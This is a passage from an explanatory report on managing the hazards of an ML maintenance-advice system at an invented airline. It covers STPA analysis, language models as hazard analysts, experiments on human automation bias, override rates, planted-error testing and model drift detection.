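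**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, aircraft damage and cancelled flights. They then define system hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss. The main hazard here is an aircraft dispatched with a faulty bleed valve. Another is an aircraft dispatched with a mistake made during an unnecessary inspection. Analysts next turn each hazard into a constraint, such as that no aircraft may leave with a faulty valve (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*).

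In STPA, a controller is anyone or anything that makes decisions about a process, and it needs feedback to make them well. The engineer controls the valve's maintenance by ordering an inspection or deferring it. Her feedback consists of the pressure chart, the machine learning model's advice and, when she opens a valve, what she finds inside. She acts on her belief about the valve's condition, which STPA calls her process model. When she defers an inspection, she loses one source of feedback about that condition. Above her, a maintenance manager decides who may defer inspections and for how long, and the supplier decides when to retrain the machine learning model.

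**Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts ask whether it could be hazardous to take it, not to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon:

| Type | Unsafe control action | System hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | Engineer defers the inspection of a valve that is close to failure | Faulty valve |
| Not taken | Engineer does not defer, and a colleague opens a sound valve | Maintenance mistake |
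| Wrong time | Engineer defers before the last flight's readings arrive | Faulty valve |
| Too long | Engineer lets a deferral run beyond the 50 flights that the estimate covers | Faulty valve |

According to Rismani and colleagues, a full description has five parts: who acts, what the action is, how it goes wrong, in what context, and which hazard it leads to. The context is easy to leave out, but it can determine whether an action is unsafe. For example, deferring a valve inspection is unsafe only when the valve is in poor condition or nobody knows its condition.

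**Loss scenarios.** The analysts then look for reasons why each unsafe action might happen. For the first row of the table they might write:

- The manufacturer has changed the seal, so the model's estimates are now too low (model drift).
- The training histories contain no desert routes, and this aircraft flies one (data bias).
- The pressure chart shows the valve sticking, but the engineer has stopped opening the chart (automation bias).
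- The engineer has doubts but believes that only the manager may overrule the model (role ambiguity).
- Nobody opens deferred valves, so neither she nor the supplier learns of earlier mistakes (missing feedback).

All four hazards in Ziakkas and colleagues' table are therefore causes of one hazard, an aircraft dispatched with a faulty valve. The fifth scenario is not in their table, and it makes the others harder to notice. In these scenarios, drift or data bias alone does not lead to dispatch, because the engineer still has to accept the advice.

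STPA is better than the other two methods at finding hazards that involve both people and software. It is weak at analysing the inside of the model, which appears in the control loop as a box. The analysis shows what follows from wrong advice and who could stop it, but not which valves the advice will be wrong for. The results also depend heavily on who takes part. Jatho and colleagues think the team's expertise limits an STPA much more than it limits a conventional analysis.

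### Hazards or causes

Whether drift and bias count as hazards depends partly on the definition used. ICAO's definition covers them, but ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, limits hazards to harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues for a broader definition, because drivers who overestimate an assistance system can become complacent and have an accident even though nothing has malfunctioned. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) go furthest in *AI Hazard Management*, defining AI hazards as root causes. Qi and colleagues compromise by using the term "latent hazard" for problems in a model or its development that cannot lead directly to an accident.

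Listing the causes as hazards is useful in practice because staff can report them. An engineer can tell the safety office that she no longer opens the pressure chart, or that the stores have a new seal, long before an aircraft leaves with a faulty valve. Each hazard can also have an owner. Schnitzer and colleagues classify their 24 AI hazards by the development stage at which they arise, the kind of method that suits them and the level at which somebody must act. Data drift, for instance, belongs to the monitoring stage and calls for technical measures, mainly by the developer. An unsuitable degree of automation concerns the whole application, so domain experts have to be involved. By contrast, "aircraft dispatched with a faulty valve" has no obvious owner, because purchasing, maintenance and the supplier can all contribute to it.

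The main argument against logging each cause separately is that assessors may then understate the risk. Drift, data bias and automation bias lead to the same consequence, so they share one severity, but separate rows split the likelihood between them. Suppose faulty valves would get through "occasionally", with a "hazardous" consequence. In ICAO's example matrix that is 4B, which is intolerable. If the assessors rate the three causes separately, each may come out as only "remote", or 3B, which is tolerable. The log would then list three tolerable risks even though the combined risk is intolerable.

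A sensible hazard log would list the causes and their owners under the system hazard and rate the risk of that hazard. This takes more work than copying a table, and no owner can close an entry just by showing that their own control is in place.

### Combined failures

Pairing each cause with its own control has a similar weakness, which a little arithmetic shows. Take a better model than the one in the earlier test. It misses 2% of faulty valves, and engineers fail to catch 30% of the ones it misses. The share of faulty valves that get through both is:

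0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose that drift doubles the first figure and complacency doubles the second:

0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024, or 2.4%

Out of 10,000 faulty valves, 240 would get through instead of 60. Two people who each assess one row of the hazard table will miss this fourfold increase. The person responsible for drift assumes engineers are as careful as ever and calculates 1.2%. The person responsible for training assumes the model is as good as ever and also gets 1.2%. Each reports an increase of 0.6 percentage points, and adding both increases to the original 0.6% gives 1.8% rather than 2.4%. The remaining 0.6 points arise only because both changes happen together.

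The model's miss rate and the engineers' can affect each other. If the supplier halves the model's misses to 1% but the engineers relax in response and overlook 60% of them, 0.6% of faulty valves still get through. The validation report would show an improvement even though the aircraft would be no safer. The airline also cannot assume that its engineers catch the model's misses as often as they catch faults in general, because a valve that the model classifies as healthy may look healthy on the chart too. The airline must therefore measure the engineers' rate on valves that the model missed. The 30% used here is invented, though experiments on automation bias have measured comparable rates.

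Continuous validation provides only the first figure, while a test after a training course may provide only the second. To control the hazard, the airline also has to track the product of the two figures, for example by opening a random sample of the valves that both the model and the engineer passed.

### What the published analyses tested

Most published applications are worked examples by the people who proposed the method. They show that the analysis can be done and what kinds of findings it produces.

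The power-grid case of Schnitzer and colleagues is typical. The system is a neural network that uses voltage and current readings to detect a type of ground fault that can start wildfires, and alerts a person who decides what to do. The researchers simulated the use of their framework by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They went through four of the 24 hazards. For drift, they proposed comparing operational data with the training data at fixed intervals and retraining the network if the two diverged. For robustness, they described a test with disturbed signals and what to do if the network failed it. They say the case shows that the framework is effective, but they report no error rates from before and after its use.

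The interviews also show that how a framework labels hazards affects which ones a project rules out. The framework defines data bias as discrimination against groups of people, and the project ruled it out because the data were all electrical readings. By that definition, the bleed-valve model has no data bias either. Its missing desert routes would count as insufficient data representation, which was not one of the four entries the researchers worked through.

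Rismani and colleagues carried out STPA on three systems: a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system and a text-to-image generator. They found that the steps could be applied with a few adaptations and wrote them up as PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety. The researchers improved its wording after four people tried an early draft and commented on it. They argue that analysing components one by one misses harm that builds up from issues that different people each consider minor; the combined-failure calculation is a simple example.

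Jatho and colleagues provide the best evidence that STPA finds problems a component test would miss. They applied it to the scores that many American states use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. The stated aim was to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the scores were designed to predict drug diversion, the illegal supply or misuse of prescriptions. The team concluded that reducing diversion might not save lives and could even lead to more deaths. An accuracy test would not reveal this, since the model could predict diversion perfectly. However, the team had no direct access to the scoring system or its data and worked from manuals, legal documents and earlier research. Its members were mostly machine learning researchers, with one sociologist and one STPA expert.

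None of these studies gave the same system to two teams using different methods and then checked the results against what later went wrong. The cost is uncertain too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a small trial by one or two people, expressly to learn what the method costs and what it brings. (Practitioners have views on both, which come up in a later section.)

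### Language models as hazard analysts

The main complaint about hazard analysis is the labour it takes, so several groups have tried using large language models for some of the work. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. One was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The researchers say they would not have thought of this hazard without such an analysis.

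They designed controls for three of the 50 and applied the last two steps of STPA to them. This showed that nothing in their monitoring plan ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard regularly or keep doing so after too many alerts. The exercise is a good argument for analysing controls as well as hazards. However, the paper is a position paper and does not compare the list with one from experienced analysts.

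*HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that writes hazard reports for high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 graded 20 reports and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness. The completeness score was lower because the reports covered the major hazards but missed some site-specific ones of the kind a local engineer would know. GPT-4 is itself a language model, so it may have overlooked other omissions.

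*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects. All of them concern a vehicle that accelerates or applies torque when it should not, and certified engineers produced the reference answers. Nine language models had to describe the hazard and then make the three ratings used in ISO 26262: how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily the driver could keep control. A lookup table turns these ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

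The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with scores of up to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. None scored above 0.2 on the causal chain from the situation to the hazardous event. The best result for the safety level was a macro-F1 of 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible hazard descriptions but are weak at classifying risk. When asked to reason step by step, the models put 41.0% of the cases that needed level A, B or C into QM, a dangerous error, compared with 14.9% without that instruction. Models later than GPT-5.5, the strongest one tested, may do better, but an airline would need to check that on its own kind of analysis.

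Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the main problem with AI-generated analysis is its effect on the engineer, rather than the accuracy of its output. An engineer who starts from such an analysis tends to think within its categories, spend her time checking what is there, and doubt any finding of her own that the AI did not make. Her manager may also give her less time because the draft took only minutes. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that she would have found alone but now misses. This is automation bias again, here affecting the safety analyst rather than the maintenance engineer.

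Siddique puts the argument into a formula. Let *q*<sub>h</sub> be the share of hazards that a person finds alone and *q*<sub>AI</sub> the share that the AI finds. If the AI goes first and one person reviews its work, the expected share is:

*Q* = *q*<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>AI</sub>) × *s* × *q*<sub>h</sub>

The term *s* is the fraction of the reviewer's ability that remains under the shadow. Siddique estimates it at about 0.10 by multiplying four factors: 0.8 for thinking within the AI's categories, 0.3 for the effort left for independent search, 0.7 for holding on to findings that the AI lacks, and 0.6 for the shorter time. With *q*<sub>h</sub> at 0.85 and *q*<sub>AI</sub> at 0.65, *Q* is 0.68, so the person and the AI together find fewer hazards than the person would alone. Under the formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards for the pair to match the person alone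 (the paper gives 74%, which does not fit its equation).

Siddique calculates 0.88 when people and the AI work independently and combine their lists at the end. That figure assumes three human analysts, while the 0.68 for the AI-first arrangement assumes one reviewer. With three reviewers, the AI-first arrangement reaches about 0.73, and with one analyst, the independent arrangement falls to about 0.84. The difference is smaller when both arrangements use the same number of people, but it remains. When a person finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI to find gaps, the figure is 0.90.

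These results depend on numbers that Siddique chose for illustration and that nobody has measured in safety engineering. If reviewers kept half of their ability instead of a tenth, the AI-first arrangement would reach 0.80. They would need to keep about two thirds for it to match 0.85. Even so, changing the order of work takes little effort. An airline can ask its engineers to write down their own scenarios before they open the AI's list, then compare the two lists to see what each missed.

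### Completeness and frequency

No analysis on paper can show that it is complete. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment whether an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm, and expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system. An airline can roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing by using two teams. If one finds 30 scenarios and the other 25, with 15 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 30 × 25 ÷ 15 = 50. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 10 would be missing. But the estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, and it leaves out anything that neither team could have imagined. The National Academies also warn that many learned systems will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases even within their intended range of conditions, so an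 analysis that was complete when it was written may later have gaps.

Nor can such an analysis show how often a scenario occurs. Qi and colleagues link their causes and mitigations in a probability network, but the probabilities in it are for illustration, and they leave open how to obtain real ones. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, get closer to data. Their language models write accident scenarios in the style of reports to NASA's voluntary scheme, and a score shows how far past reports support each combination of causes:

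π = Σ δ<sub>k</sub> ÷ C(*p*, *k*), summed over *k* from 1 to *p*

In this formula, *p* is the number of causes in the scenario, C(*p*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of them, and δ<sub>k</sub> is the number of those picks that have appeared with the same outcome in at least one report. Suppose a scenario combines icing and a communication breakdown, with an emergency landing as the outcome. If each cause has preceded an emergency landing in some report, but no report has both causes preceding one, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2.

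One report counts as much as five hundred, so a high score shows that an event has happened before, but not how often. Mascia and colleagues state that their tool rates an event's plausibility, not its probability. Wrong deferrals that nobody discovers are never reported, so the score could make the airline's main hazard look implausible.

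## Experiments on automation bias and on training against it

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, which a hazard analysis cannot do. In the usual design, participants do a task with an automated aid that the experimenter makes wrong on a few occasions. They have other information that would reveal the mistake, such as an accurate gauge next to the aid's message. The experimenter counts how often they follow the aid anyway and compares them with people who had no aid or whose aid was right.

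The measured harm from bad advice depends on the comparison group. If doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with good advice and 60% with bad advice, then bad advice lowers accuracy by 10 points compared with no advice and by 25 points compared with good advice. The second figure is larger because it includes the 15 points that good advice would have added. Several medical experiments include only the second comparison.

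Researchers on automation bias call following wrong advice an error of commission, and missing a problem that the aid did not flag an error of omission. An error of omission could occur at the airline if the data link failed and the screen showed nothing for a valve, because an engineer used to waiting for the advice might not look at that valve. A control can reduce one kind of error without changing the other.

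### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka and her collaborators, among them Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, did the founding work in the 1990s with simulated flying tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters said that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for six others.

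Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it did not. An airline that tracked only the total would record an improvement, even if those 12 events were the dangerous ones.

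The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So telling people that an aid is imperfect is not enough, since these students already believed it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that automation bias and role ambiguity, which Ziakkas and colleagues list in separate rows of their table, may reinforce each other.

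Two reviews later drew this research together, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises both. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) covered aviation, medicine and the military, and explained complacency and automation bias as problems in how people divide their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) focused on software that advises doctors, and documented how often the bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. If the attention account is right, telling busy engineers to be more careful is unlikely to help much, because it gives them no more attention to divide.

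### Doctors with AI advice

Recent experiments with AI aids come largely from medicine, and these have the advantage of testing professionals on something close to their daily work. Research also continues in aviation, where *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how the errors of an imperfect aid affect trust and reliance in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

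Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct category in these percentages of cases:

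| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings, so part of the gap between the columns comes from losing the benefit of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The error rate was also high, at 12 in 40. A real aid would presumably be wrong less often, leading to fewer errors in total but also giving readers fewer chances to become suspicious.

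Those radiologists were mostly tempted to follow a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of cancers that the AI failed to flag. In these cases, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancer cases less often and for shorter periods, as the attention account would predict.

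*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

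Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably larger. Because every participant had taken the 20-hour course, the trial does not measure how much the course helped, but it does show that a serious problem remained after the training.

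Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would learn from treatment results that an AI was wrong. The AI sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not, although all the patients responded equally. The doctors treated one patient after another and saw each result, which gave them enough information to discover the mistake, but they went on trusting the classification. In a second experiment the treatment did nothing for anyone, and the doctors did not notice that either.

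For the airline, this weakens the case for relying on feedback alone. Opening a sample of deferred valves produces evidence of the model's mistakes, but engineers who see the results one valve at a time may not draw the right conclusion, so somebody has to add up the results and tell them the totals.

### Instruction and practice

Skitka ran a second experiment that comes close to a direct test of the first row in the four-row table. The participants were 144 students, and half of the crews had one person and half had two. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group was also told that they must check, and was taught about both kinds of error and how to prevent them. For half of the participants, the screen also displayed the word "Verify" beside each directive.

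| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias to students cut their errors of commission by about a third compared with the weakest instruction, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The order to check made no reliable difference on its own, and neither did the word on the screen or the second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

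These experiments give some support for training that covers automation bias itself, but little for simply telling people to verify. A written procedure at an airline has more force than an instruction to a student, since a supervisor can enforce it. But the result for two-person crews is a reason to doubt that requiring a second signature will control automation bias.

Practice with a failing aid has a stronger but narrow effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid might fail. For about half of the 23 students whose data were analysed, it missed two faults out of ten during training.

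The test lasted 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others missed it. The warned students had evidently learned from the first miss what they had not learned in training. An airline would want its engineers to learn this in training, before the valve is on an aircraft.

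But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of participants followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment had found the reverse pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A course for the bleed-valve engineers would therefore need examples both of wrong deferrals and of valves that the software fails to warn about.

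It is much less clear how long the lesson lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used the same kind of simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. The final diagnosis misled 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier (20.4%) and only 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%).

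The session length also varied, and the benefit of seeing an earlier failure may have faded in longer sessions. After five correct diagnoses in between, or about half an hour, the wrong advice misled 6 of the 22 students who had not seen the earlier failure and none of the 22 who had. After twenty correct diagnoses, or about two hours, it misled 3 and 2 students respectively. Groups of 22 are too small to prove that the benefit faded, and students who had seen a failure still looked up slightly more of the relevant readings. But an airline that repeats its training once a year would need the effect to last much longer than the two hours tracked in this experiment.

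Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at how the 11 misled students went wrong. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened every relevant display and still followed the wrong advice, and four of these five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. An authority might accept a log of how often engineers open the pressure chart as evidence of verification, but all five students would have appeared careful in such a log. It would be safer to have the engineer enter a reading from the chart, or her own judgement of the valve, before she can sign.

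*Do as AI say*, a study of doctors' reliance on advice, proposes a practical version of this training, in which staff work through a library of selected cases that show an aid's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it. How to design such a course is still an open question, but an airline could begin with the failures that its own model missed in testing.

### Accountability, displays and first judgements

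Holding people accountable for their decisions is a possible control for the first and fourth rows of the table, but experiments on it have had mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed a similar accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. A policy that assigns responsibility to engineers may not make them feel accountable.

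When they described their decisions, the pilots in that experiment also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. An engineer who tells an investigator that she looked at the chart may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

Changes to the display look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, together with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial did not test the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings separately, so either might account for most of the difference.

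The traffic light came from three language models of different families, so it was in effect a second opinion, which helps when those models are right and the main one is wrong. If all of them make the same mistake, the light will make bad advice look more trustworthy. EASA raises this problem of correlated errors about backup models. For the bleed-valve model, a rating based on whether the valve type and route appear in the training data might be more useful than a vote among models that share the same gaps.

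Explanations have worked less well. Jabbour's team gave clinicians a systematically biased AI model, sometimes with explanations of its predictions. According to figures reported by McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model and by 9.1 points when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with explanations. Unlike the mammography experiment, this study compared bad advice with no advice.

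Another approach is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the advice, as two recent experiments did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong one. In 29 assessments, they corrected a mistake after seeing the AI estimate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

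These rates are far below those in the mammography experiment, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The 560 pathology assessments include those where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher than 7%. Neither result comes from a comparison with people who saw the advice first, and the tasks differ too. Forming a judgement first is a sensible precaution, and it fits what Siddique recommends for safety analysts, but its benefit has not yet been properly tested in these settings. It also has a drawback. In both samples of the West Point study, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, which at the airline would mean opening sound valves.

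### Laboratory tasks and experienced staff

A common objection to these findings is that laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem, because students and online workers have little at stake, are new to the task, and may want to finish quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The three of the nine that tested domain experts on their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

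Within a profession, more senior people may also be less prone to automation bias. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of an error due to automation bias were less than a tenth as high at a higher training level (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

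The reply is right that nobody should apply a figure from students to licensed engineers, but professionals have the same problem. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were doing a familiar task, and the very experienced ones still lost about 37 points when the suggestion was wrong. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, who performed 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

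Laboratory experiments could also understate the effect. Participants often know that errors are coming, and they work with the aid for only an hour or two. Over months, the invented airline's engineers would see about 470 sound deferrals for every wrong one. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between five and twenty correct diagnoses before a wrong one, but both numbers are small. Time pressure is another difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an editorial on the Jabbour study, which expected the pressures of clinical work to make such errors worse. The pathology experiment partly supports this, since time pressure made the errors resulting from automation bias larger but left its frequency at about 7%.

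In these experiments, people accepted between a few per cent and about three quarters of the wrong advice they were given, depending on the people, the task and the screen. Because the results vary so much, an airline cannot take a figure from them for its risk assessment and has to measure how often its own engineers accept wrong advice.

### Override rates

The measure closest to hand is the one that Ziakkas and colleagues suggest tracking, the override rate, or share of recommendations that staff reject. It depends on three quantities:

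*R* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *R* is the override rate, *e* is the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that engineers override, and *f* is the share of sound ones that they override. The airline most needs to know *c*, the catch rate, but it can learn very little about *c* from *R*.

In the invented test, about one deferral in 470 was wrong, or roughly 20 in 10,000. Even if engineers caught all 20, the catches would contribute only 0.2 percentage points to *R*. An override rate of 8% would consist almost entirely of sound advice that engineers had rejected. If the rate then falls to 2%, as in the earlier example, the two possible explanations look like this for 10,000 deferral recommendations:

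| Situation | Wrong advice | Caught | Sound advice overridden | Override rate | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 14 | 788 | 8.0% | 6 |
| Model has improved | 10 | 7 | 190 | 2.0% | 3 |
| Engineers have stopped checking | 20 | 2 | 200 | 2.0% | 18 |

The override rate is 2% in both cases, but the number of faulty valves that get through has halved in one and tripled in the other. A high override rate is not reassuring either, because people may be rejecting good advice while accepting bad advice.

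### Planted errors

The experiments suggest a better measure. Skitka knew which directives were wrong because she had made them wrong. An airline could similarly plant cases with known answers and deliberately wrong advice in engineers' regular work. For example, the safety office could take the sensor history of a valve that later failed, give it a current date, attach the recommendation "defer" and record whether the engineer signs. To test for errors of omission, it could plant a failing valve for which the software shows no advice.

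Because the safety office writes the advice, the model's accuracy does not affect the result. If engineers catch 70% of the planted errors in January and 40% of an equally difficult set in December, their checking has worsened. If they still catch 70% while the override rate falls, a better model is the more likely explanation, and the airline can confirm it by opening a random sample of deferred valves.

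Planting errors is also much faster than waiting for real ones. At one wrong deferral in 470, the airline would need about 23,500 deferrals to collect 50 natural errors, and someone would have to open every valve to find them. Planting 50 errors takes only 50 decisions. If the engineers catch 35 of them, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the airline would need roughly 93 planted cases in each period, which would take engineers about 23 hours at 15 minutes per case.

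Planted cases also have drawbacks that are harder to measure in hours. A planted deferral must never reach the real maintenance schedule, and an engineer who spots the fault must not be sent to open a healthy valve, so the software has to cancel each case as soon as the engineer decides. The airline has to test this cancellation, because planting cases adds a new hazard. Staff may also feel tricked, so they should know in advance that the programme exists. The safety policy should rule out discipline for a missed case, for the same reason that it protects people who report their own errors.

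The planted cases also need to be realistic. A valve that failed dramatically may be easier to recognise on the chart than one that the model misses, and an airline that planted easier cases would overestimate its engineers' catch rate. The best material is the model's own past misses, but the invented test produced only four.

Planting errors frequently changes the behaviour that the airline is trying to measure. If one recommendation in 50 is a planted error, wrong advice becomes about ten times as common, and engineers who know this will probably look harder. The measured catch rate then applies only while the programme runs. Planted errors can also serve as training if the safety office reveals each one soon afterwards, because they give engineers more experience of wrong advice. This kind of practice reduced errors in the simulations and may need to be repeated often. But engineers who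 lose too much trust in the model will open more sound valves, so the airline should also plant some cases with correct advice and count how many of those its engineers reject.

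## The statistics of detecting model drift

Planted errors show how often engineers catch wrong advice. The combined failure rate also depends on how often the model gives wrong advice, which drift can change. To measure how often the model is wrong, the airline needs real valves whose condition somebody has confirmed.

### What can change

Let *x* be the inputs, here a valve's pressure and temperature history, and *y* the correct answer, here whether the valve fails within the next 50 flights. P(*x*) describes how often each kind of history occurs, P(*y*) how often valves fail, and P(*y*|*x*) how likely a valve with a given history is to fail. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines drift as a change over time in P(*x*, *y*), the joint distribution of inputs and answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital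 Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*) does not. The airline might move aircraft to hotter routes, making high temperatures common, while a valve with a given history remains as likely to fail as before. In label shift, P(*y*) changes but failing valves still look the same in the data. If an ageing fleet doubles the share of failing valves from 2% to 4%, the model in the invented test still misses one in ten of them, but the share of deferrals that are wrong rises from about one in 470 to about one in 230. In concept drift, P(*y*|*x*) changes. With the new seal, for example, a history that used to mean a sound valve now sometimes comes from one that is about to fail.

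Several of these can happen at the same time, and at different speeds. The new seal would cause sudden drift if mechanics fitted it to the whole fleet in a week, and gradual drift if they fitted it only when old valves came in for overhaul. Summer heat causes drift that recurs every year.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift from data corruption. A badly recalibrated pressure sensor changes the recorded *x* even though the valves are the same. The right response is to repair the data, because a model retrained on the faulty readings would learn the fault.

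### Scoring the model against confirmed answers

The most direct monitors compare the model's outputs with ground truth. Staff can plot the miss rate for each period on a control chart and investigate when a point crosses a limit. Many automatic detectors work similarly. For example, the Early Drift Detection Method, which Khan and Sadaoui describe, tracks the number of cases between errors. It gives a warning when a measure based on that gap falls below 95% of its highest value, and signals drift at 90%.

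A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence over time, so it can pick up a small rise that never pushes a single month over the limit. Suppose the airline wants to detect a rise in missed faults from 2% to 4%. After each confirmed faulty valve, it updates a running score:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + *w*)

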